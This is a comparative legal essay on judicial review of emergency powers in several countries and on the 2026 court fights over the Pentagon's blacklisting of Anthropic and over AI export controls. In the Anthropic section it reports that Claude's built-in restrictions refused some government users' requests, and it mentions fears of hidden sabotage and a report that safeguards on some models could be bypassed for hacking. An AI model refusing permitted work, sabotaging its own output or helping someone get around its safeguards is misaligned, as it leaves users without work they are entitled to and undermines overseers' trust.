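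Posner and Vermeule claim in *The Executive Unbound* that politics restrains presidents more than law does. This record gives them some support, but the politics that mattered was inside the president's party, not in the polls. Two pending cases allow a fairer test because they are undecided. On December 9, 2026, the justices will hear a dispute about deporting people to countries other than their own. According to Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, they will probably consider early in 2027 whether the government can deny bond hearings to immigrants who entered unlawfully, even decades ago. Republicans are far more united on immigration than on tariffs, so on Huq's account Trump should win both.

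## How have high courts outside the United States handled emergency powers?

In the United States, a court can hear an emergency case only after somebody sues, no general law defines an emergency, and judges seldom face a deadline. These features hardly ever change, so American history cannot show how much they matter. Colombia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, reviews every emergency decree, even if nobody challenges it. Canada's emergency law defines an emergency. In South Korea, a majority of parliament can end martial law against the president's wishes.

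| Country and measure | What the judges reviewed | Time to the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, wartime detention (1941) | Whether a minister had grounds to detain one man | 17 months | Government won |
| India, suspension of rights (1976) | Whether detainees could go to court at all | 10 months | Government won |
| Israel, harsh interrogation (1999) | Whether any law allowed it | 5 years from the first petition | Court banned the methods |
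| Britain, detention of foreign suspects (2004) | Whether the detention power was necessary and fair | 3 years | Parliament replaced the power |
| Canada, protest emergency (2024) | Whether the legal conditions for an emergency existed | 23 months | Unlawful, with a final appeal pending |
| Colombia, budget emergency (2026) | The same | 38 days to suspend it, 108 to strike it down | The declaration and its taxes fell |
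| South Korea, martial law (2025) | Whether the declaration was lawful | 4 months | Court removed the president |

### Judges who stepped aside

In May 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the British government detained a businessman named Robert Liversidge without trial. A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile associations. An earlier version required only that he be "satisfied" that detention was necessary, but members of Parliament objected and got the wording changed. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the reasonable cause was.

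In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled 4–1 that the home secretary only had to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause to detain someone, and did not have to tell a court what the cause was. Lord Atkin dissented, writing that "if A has a broken ankle" does not mean "if A thinks that he has a broken ankle". He accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". British judges eventually accepted his view, and in 1980 one called the majority "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". Even so, *Not Such an Emergency*, a comment on the recent Canadian litigation, describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when courts in the English tradition review declared emergencies.

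In June 1975, two weeks after a court voided Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament, her government declared an emergency. It jailed more than 100,000 people without trial and suspended the right to ask a court to enforce the constitution's protection of life and liberty. Several regional high courts ruled that judges could still check whether a detention complied with the detention law. In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), India's Supreme Court reversed those rulings, 4–1. At the hearing, Justice H. R. Khanna had asked whether the courts would be powerless even if an official unlawfully killed someone, and the government's lawyer said they would.

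Khanna dissented. The following January, Gandhi passed him over for chief justice, and he resigned. His colleagues could have expected such treatment, because in 1973 her government had passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it. Strategic accounts of judging fit this case better than they fit any of the American cases.

Indian voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, after 21 months of emergency. Posner and Vermeule rely on this political check, although it depended on her decision to hold an election. The next parliament amended the constitution so that no emergency can suspend the courts' power to protect life and liberty. The Supreme Court did not overrule *ADM Jabalpur* until 2017, in a case about privacy. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had been in the 1976 majority, called the majority's opinions "seriously flawed". The overruling had little practical effect because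 the amendment had been in force for almost four decades.

### Rejecting the measure but not the emergency

After September 11, Britain suspected some foreigners of terrorism but could not deport them because they might be tortured in their home countries. A law of December 2001 let the home secretary detain them indefinitely without trial, and several were held in Belmarsh prison in London. To allow these detentions, the government had to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention permits this in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

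In *A v. Home Secretary* (2004), eight of nine judges in the House of Lords accepted that an emergency threatened the life of the nation, some of them with misgivings. Only Lord Hoffmann disagreed, writing that the real threat to the life of the nation came from "laws such as these". But eight of the nine also ruled against the detention power, mainly because it applied only to foreigners. The government believed that some British citizens were dangerous too, yet it was managing without detaining them. The foreign suspects were also free to leave for any country that would take them, which was hard to square with the claim that they were dangerous terrorists. The judges could identify both problems without deciding how likely an attack was.

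British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the ruling did not free the detainees. They stayed in custody or under strict bail until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could include curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. These were milder than prison, but the government responded to the ruling about discrimination partly by applying them to citizens as well. Judges later rejected the longest curfews, and a 2011 law replaced control orders with somewhat lighter restrictions.

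Israel has been under a declared emergency since 1948. In September 1999 its Supreme Court ruled on the methods that the Shin Bet, the internal security service, used to question suspects, including violent shaking, painful positions and sleep deprivation. The government said the methods had prevented bombings. The Court's president, Aharon Barak, held that they were unlawful because no statute authorised them, though he acknowledged that a democracy must often fight "with one hand tied behind its back". An interrogator who used force to stop an imminent attack might be able to plead necessity if prosecuted, but necessity could not justify general rules permitting force in advance.

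This process-based review left Israel's parliament free to try to authorise the methods by law. Parliament did not do so, even during the suicide bombings of the following years. Interrogators seem to have used the banned methods much less often, but complaints continued, and in 2018 the Court upheld a decision not to prosecute interrogators accused of using force on a suspect.

Israel's high court was much more cautious in urgent cases and in challenges to the emergency itself. In 1996 it lifted a temporary ban on using force against one prisoner after the government said he knew about planned attacks. It also rejected a petition against the permanent state of emergency, 13 years after the petition was filed in 1999.

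Courts in both countries ruled while the threat of terrorism was real, which counts against the idea that judges always wait for the danger to pass. But the measures had been in place for years by then, so delay was less dangerous than it would be in the first week of a crisis.

### Canada: a legal definition of an emergency

Under Canada's old War Measures Act, the cabinet's proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that a war or insurrection existed, so judges could not review whether one did. Parliament replaced it in 1988 with the Emergencies Act, which requires the cabinet to have "reasonable grounds" for believing that a national emergency exists. To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet must point to a threat such as espionage or serious political violence. The situation must also be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

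Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022, after truckers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules had occupied central Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. It banned some gatherings and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved without a court order. Banks froze about 257 accounts. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

In January 2024 Judge Richard Mosley ruled that Canada's declaration of an emergency had been unlawful, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed two years later in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The appeal court held that judges should give the cabinet a lot of freedom to decide whether to declare an emergency if the legal conditions for one exist. They should defer much less on whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe that those conditions existed,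 which is an objective question.

The government's evidence on that question was weak. Canada's intelligence service had concluded that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a threat to national security. The head of the national police thought officers had not yet used all their existing powers, but had no chance to tell the ministers' crisis group. The police had also cleared the busiest blocked crossing the day before the declaration.

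The Act's wording strongly influenced the ruling. The judges wrote that the government's plea for deference "could well have carried the day" if Parliament had left the emergency undefined. The original bill required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Parliament changed this to require "reasonable grounds", and the responsible minister said the change would let people challenge a declaration in court.

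British legislators had won almost the same change in 1939, but it did not help Liversidge. One reason the outcomes differed is that Canadian judges could read the parliamentary debates, which British judges of the 1940s refused to consult. Another may be that Britain was fighting for survival in 1941, whereas Mosley ruled almost two years after the trucks had left Ottawa. Nobody knows how Canadian judges would have ruled during the nine-day emergency itself.

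The Canadian government also has a reasonable case that it was right. A public inquiry, which the Act requires after every emergency, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test. Mosley himself wrote that he might have agreed with the declaration if he had been in cabinet. The appeal court called this irrelevant, because judges in the ministers' position would sometimes make mistakes too. The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (Bronskill, 2026, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*).

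Canada's Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear the case. The docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists filing deadlines through May 10, 2027, and no hearing date yet, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the emergency. That ruling can do little for the people whose accounts the banks froze. In the Federal Court's *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada* (2024), even the winning side received only a declaration that the government had acted unlawfully and was not awarded its legal costs.

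But an American court might not have ruled. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the Alien Enemies Act case once the government had removed the people who sued. Canadian judges can decide a dispute that is already over if a ruling would give useful guidance, and they also let two civil liberties groups sue on the public's behalf.

### Colombia: review without a lawsuit

Colombia's 1991 constitution lets a president declare an economic, social or ecological emergency for up to 30 days at a time and 90 days a year. During that time the president can issue decrees with the force of law, including ones that impose new taxes. The government must send every decree to the Constitutional Court. The judges ask whether a new and unforeseeable event has occurred, whether it is grave, and whether the government's ordinary powers are inadequate.

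Colombia's Constitutional Court has struck down emergency declarations by presidents of very different politics. In October 1995 it rejected one that Ernesto Samper had issued over violence, because it considered the violence a long-standing problem. Two weeks later gunmen killed a leading opposition politician, Samper declared another emergency, and the Court upheld it. In 2010 it struck down Álvaro Uribe's emergency over the finances of the health system, although Uribe was very popular. In 2023 it struck down Gustavo Petro's emergency over water and food shortages in the region of La Guajira, but let measures to supply water continue for a year. Delaying part of a ruling in this way limits the damage if judges have underestimated a crisis.

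Petro also issued the latest declaration to be struck down. Congress had refused to pass two bills to finance the budget, and on December 22, 2025, Petro declared an emergency over the resulting shortfall. A week later he imposed temporary taxes by decree. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026) rejects all eight reasons he gave. According to the court, unpaid court judgments and limits on borrowing, for instance, were old problems, and any government that sends a tax bill to Congress knows that it may fail. Worsening public security belonged under a different kind of emergency, with its own rules.

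The Rio Times gives the vote as 6–2 and quotes Petro's response: "They want to strangle us because we are a different government". Petro had issued the tax decree under the emergency powers (EY, 2026). It had no other legal basis, so it fell with the declaration.

The case also bears on the claim that judges know too little to review an emergency. The Court asked outside experts for evidence, including several former finance ministers. One calculated that the expenses Petro cited made up only 2.87% of the national budget. Consulting experts worked well for a budget crisis because most of the figures were public, but it would be harder if the government's case rested on secret intelligence.

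Automatic review still came too late to stop the emergency itself. The judges were on holiday when Petro declared it, and they took up the decree only when they returned, according to Semana's *Estados de excepción le pone límites a la vacancia judicial* (2026). They suspended the decree on January 29, about a week after the 30-day emergency had ended. Review mattered mainly because the taxes could outlast the emergency. In September 2026 the Court decided that its holidays would no longer delay such cases, according to El Espectador's *Corte Constitucional* (2026).

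The suspension was also controversial. Colombia One's *Colombia's Constitutional Court Temporarily Halts Petro's Economic Emergency* cites press reports that the Court had never before suspended an economic emergency while still considering the case. Sur's *El ocaso del principio de legalidad*, an essay hostile to the ruling, argues that no law gave the Court that power. The objection deserves some weight, because a court that invents powers to restrain a president can be accused of the same overreach. Without a suspension, however, a government can collect an unlawful tax for months before the court rules.

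The Court has also upheld emergencies while narrowing their scope. Petro declared another emergency within weeks of the suspension. The judges upheld it in June but confined it to 181 municipalities that the disaster agency had reported to be at risk, according to Trujillo Velásquez's *Sala Plena de la Corte Constitucional avaló emergencia declarada en febrero* (2026). Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, declared an emergency after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in August 2026, and the Court upheld it 7–1 in November. According to Radio Santa Fe's *Corte Constitucional avaló la emergencia económica por terremoto* (2026), the judges limited the extra powers and money to municipalities with verified damage. Narrowing an emergency allows a court to restrict the executive while leaving the government with the means to respond.

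### South Korea: parliament acts first

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to South Korea's parliament. Enough legislators got into the building to vote down the declaration within hours, and Yoon lifted martial law, as the constitution required. Congress had a similar power to end American emergencies by vote until *INS v. Chadha*.

Parliament impeached Yoon on December 14, and under South Korean law the Constitutional Court decides whether an impeached president loses office. The court held 11 hearings between January 14 and February 25, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* shows that the judges first held that they could review the declaration of martial law, even if it was a highly political decision.

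On April 4, 2025, all eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to remove President Yoon, who had declared martial law. The constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency. Yoon had complained that the opposition was blocking his budget and impeaching his officials, but the judges found that this was ordinary political conflict. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports that the presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes after the decision.

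South Korea's Constitutional Court went further than any other court in the table, but it also had an unusually easy case. The facts were public because soldiers had entered parliament on live television, and martial law was already over. Yoon's opponents controlled parliament, so the regime politics account would also have predicted his defeat. Legislators had the harder and more urgent task of stopping martial law while troops were in the building.

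### Evidence from more countries

Seven famous rulings are not a representative sample, and Levey's statistics cover only one foreign court. Ginsburg and Versteeg's *The Bound Executive* (2020) surveyed responses to the first months of COVID-19 in more than 100 countries. It found that courts, legislatures and regional governments played important roles in constraining national executives.

Some courts acted quickly. Kosovo's Constitutional Court ruled against limits on movement eight days after the government announced them, and Malawi's High Court blocked a lockdown before it began. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic* quotes Ginsburg and Versteeg's argument that several institutions together are more likely than an executive alone to produce measures that do not discriminate and end on time.

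The survey is good evidence against the strongest version of Posner and Vermeule's prediction, because it covers the period when they expect the least resistance. It is weaker evidence that most courts imposed real limits, because a legislature can take part in an emergency response by approving whatever the government wants, and a court can review a measure and uphold it. An epidemic also gives the executive less of an information advantage than a terrorist plot does, since governments publish infection counts.

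Sievert and Epperly (2019), in *Conflict and Courts*, compared judges' independence, on paper and in practice, in democracies before and after a conflict began. They found that conflict makes both losses and gains in independence more likely, although many scholars assume that war weakens courts. They found the same pattern in the United States after the Civil War began. In 1867, for example, Congress gave federal courts broader powers over habeas corpus, and in 1868 it blocked McCardle's appeal.

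Their study measures judicial independence, not willingness to rule against the government. The judges in *Liversidge* were as independent as any in the world, yet they ruled for the government. But without independence, the rest of the design hardly matters. El Salvador's legislature replaced all five judges of the country's constitutional chamber in May 2021. Ten months later the government suspended basic rights to fight gangs, and it has renewed the suspension repeatedly.

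### What could the United States copy?

A definition of an emergency would be the easiest thing for the United States to borrow from foreign law. Congress could add one to the National Emergencies Act, although a president could veto the change. It would supply the standard that Judge McFadden found missing in the border wall case. If Congress adopted Colombia's requirement of a new and unforeseeable event, the 2025 emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits would probably not qualify. But judges can let the executive alone decide whether even a clear condition has been met, as they did in *Liversidge*.

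Automatic review would be much harder to copy. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between opposing parties, and the justices refused in 1793 to give President Washington legal advice. Congress therefore probably could not send every declaration to the Supreme Court. It could let anyone harmed by a measure sue immediately before a three-judge court, with a direct appeal to the justices, as it has done for some election laws. Courts still could not review a declaration that had not yet injured anyone.

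Congress could instead make its review automatic by ending every emergency after 30 days unless both chambers vote to continue it. *Chadha* would not bar this, because the law itself would end the emergency and a veto could not prolong it.

More than two dozen American states approved limits on governors' emergency powers during the pandemic, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Reason, a libertarian magazine. Some set time limits or require the legislature to approve an extension. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the backlash a shortsighted overcorrection that stripped governors of powers they had built up over generations. This criticism is strongest where legislatures took away powers that a governor needs in the first days of a crisis. A rule that lets governors keep those powers at first and requires a legislative vote afterward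 is easier to defend.

Congress could also set deadlines for courts, since it can tell judges to give a case priority. The steel companies got a Supreme Court ruling in 55 days without a deadline, whereas the Canadian litigation has lasted more than four years. A very short deadline would make judges rule when they know least about the danger. It would also achieve little if they then suspended their own rulings, as they did in the tariff case.

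## How did courts rule when the Pentagon blacklisted an AI company?

The most direct evidence of how American judges treat a security dispute with an AI developer comes from the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned it from defense work. Two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's reasons, and one ruled for Anthropic while the other ruled for the Pentagon. The dispute is an imperfect test of emergency powers, because President Trump declared no emergency over the company and the government seized nothing. The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, since no company is entitled to its business. The rulings are still relevant because the Pentagon acted in the name of national security during a war.

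### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

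On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. He signed the formal determinations on March 3. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production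 Act.

### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power, but only the D.C. Circuit in Washington can hear challenges to its use. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. The one in the D.C. Circuit challenged the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The other, before a trial judge in California, challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 label.

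| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim relief | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Legal definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate it |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
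| Notice to the company | Required before the ban | Prompt notice afterward was enough |
| The government's evidence | "Slim" | "Ample" |

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

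Less than two weeks after Lin's injunction, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that American forces were using AI tools in the conflict with Iran.

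Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court still called the harm "contained". Lin had already blocked the broadest orders, which probably made the remaining harm look smaller. Both courts ruled during the war, so the war alone can't explain their different results.

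### Why Anthropic won in California

In her August judgment, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the ban. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the ban even without them.

The Pentagon's whole written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had also attacked Anthropic's ideology in their posts.

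The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. This is plausible, because the ban followed the refusal and Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without being punished. But Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

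Lin also held that Anthropic should have received a warning and a chance to respond before the ban, as the Fifth Amendment requires unless there is real urgency. A response might have corrected a basic mistake by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

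The government then dropped that claim and argued that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. A deliberately hidden flaw could escape such tests, but the government offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate.

These facts count against the argument that judges should defer to the executive because it knows more. Although the Pentagon knew more than Lin about military operations, it knew less than Anthropic about how Anthropic's software worked. Secrecy didn't hinder judicial review either, because the government filed its entire administrative record publicly.

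Under Section 3252, the Pentagon also had to find that less intrusive measures would not work. Hegseth asserted this, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. She concluded that Congress meant the statute for covert sabotage, not for a company openly insisting on contract terms. Lawfare, a site about national security law, notes that Congress passed it after foreign spies infected classified military networks through a USB drive. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

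The government won one important claim. Anthropic had cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Challengers in most of the recent economic cases won by showing that Congress had not authorised a measure, whereas Anthropic defeated Trump's order because of how and why the government had acted against it.

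### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would work as needed. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

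Lin had considered similar incidents and found them much less worrying. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had complained about refused requests, but it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

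These incidents are poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its software, though they are better evidence that an official could reasonably worry about Claude refusing a task at a bad moment. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the argument in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the government's "crazy rhetoric" and its claim about a remote shutdown, since the concern that "the model is unpredictable" remained. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasised trust and warned that Anthropic might add new restrictions later.

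The Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander cannot stop during a battle to negotiate over terms of service. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

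This argument also explains how a product can be both essential to national security and a danger to it, because an army that depends on a supplier has more to lose if the supplier refuses. Lin saw a contradiction between calling Anthropic a danger and threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which she thought treated the company as essential. The threat is harder to reconcile with a fear of secret sabotage, because forcing a hostile company to supply its software would not make the software safer.

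Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The exclusion also kept contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If an unpredictable model and a breakdown of trust are enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could apply it to almost any AI company that rejects its terms.

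Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May argument, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). The judges' positions only partly fit a partisan explanation. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson.

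### Could both courts be right?

The disagreement stems partly from differences between the statutes. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", a term that seems ill-suited to an American company with a security clearance. The 2018 Act covers "any person", and its list of dangers includes manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. A judge could reasonably hold that Anthropic fell under the 2018 Act but not Section 3252.

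The disagreement about notice is harder to explain by the difference in statutes, since the Constitution applies to both. The 2018 Act lets an agency act first and give notice later if there is an urgent national security need. The D.C. Circuit accepted this procedure because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair chance to object. Lin relied on other D.C. Circuit decisions that required notice beforehand unless the government could show a specific need for speed, including one from August 2026 about a firm labeled a "Chinese military company". The war makes the Pentagon's claim of urgency more credible, but the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months weakens it.

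The courts examined the motives for somewhat different conduct. Lin reviewed the angry posts as official acts, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. They also described Anthropic's speech differently. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon acted over the refused contract term, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which Michael had expressly listed as a reason for distrust. Her account seems to me more convincing on that narrower question.

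The law is unsettled on how far judges should defer in such a case. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court accepted a plausible security reason despite evidence of hostility, but a year later it rejected the first Trump administration's stated reason for a census question as contrived. Just Security argues that neither decision settles how judges should treat an agency penalty whose security rationale looks like a pretext. It would have courts defer strongly to a decision that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not to a punishment for speaking out. This distinction is hard to apply because excluding a supplier can be both a security decision and a punishment.

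### What happened afterward

Lin refused to delay her final injunction by even seven days. Anthropic's victory in California therefore protected it from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's attempt to cut off its business with military contractors. But the exclusion under the 2018 Act stayed in force throughout. The D.C. Circuit upheld it 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition, about three weeks after the Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems.

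The label may also affect business that it does not legally cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Other parts of the government had moved closer to the company. Amodei discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with White House officials in April, and news reports cited in Lin's judgment indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

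On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, when Congress's statements suggest it was worried about different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

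The request for a rehearing was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

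## What does the record predict for an emergency over an AI race?

An AI race emergency would be an emergency declared over the danger that a rival state will be first to reach a decisive AI capability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. No president had declared one by December 2026. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to switch off its best models worldwide without declaring an emergency, and no judge ever ruled on the order.

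### An order that no judge reviewed

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, The Next Web (2026) reports. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models for hacking.

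The Commerce Department relied mainly on a 2018 export control law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the department's reading of that law novel. The department had never treated access to a model as an export, and it had stated in three advisory opinions, still on its website, that remote access to software is not one. A bill pending in Congress would give the department the power it assumed it already had. In July an official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

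The order looks vulnerable under the approach the Supreme Court took to tariffs, but the challenge to it did not last. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Three days later, the department exempted some approved organisations. It lifted the controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included detecting and fixing security risks, the German broadcaster DW reports. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it.

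Other developers complied with government requests without being ordered to. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary" system in which the National Security Agency uses a classified test to identify the most capable models. Developers then give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners". The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on June 26 OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model broadly. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argues that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

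Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* offers a less coercive explanation: the leading companies benefit from a partnership that protects them from smaller competitors. Both are plausible, and they have the same consequence for courts, because a company that agrees to a restriction does not sue over it.

### Who wants more federal control?

Some proposals would make the government a part owner of AI companies. In June, Trump said of the companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government had already bought into 40 companies in other industries by November. It paid for much of its 9.9% share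 of the chipmaker Intel with grants that Intel was already due to receive.

Others want the government to protect the developers from spies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June told agencies to guard the most advanced models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that security at these companies is a national responsibility and should not be left to business decisions.

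The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes going much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying for them. Courts would almost certainly reject that, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

The main economic objection is that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this case and prefers broad taxes or general regulations. The Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but points out that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early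 access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It wants Congress to require disclosure and guarantee access to the courts.

Secrecy would also make a lawsuit harder to win, because a developer would struggle to prove that officials broke a standard they had not published. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says the administration finalised its framework for reviewing models in August but had not published it by mid-October. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) says nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to win approval.

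### How would an AI race differ from a war?

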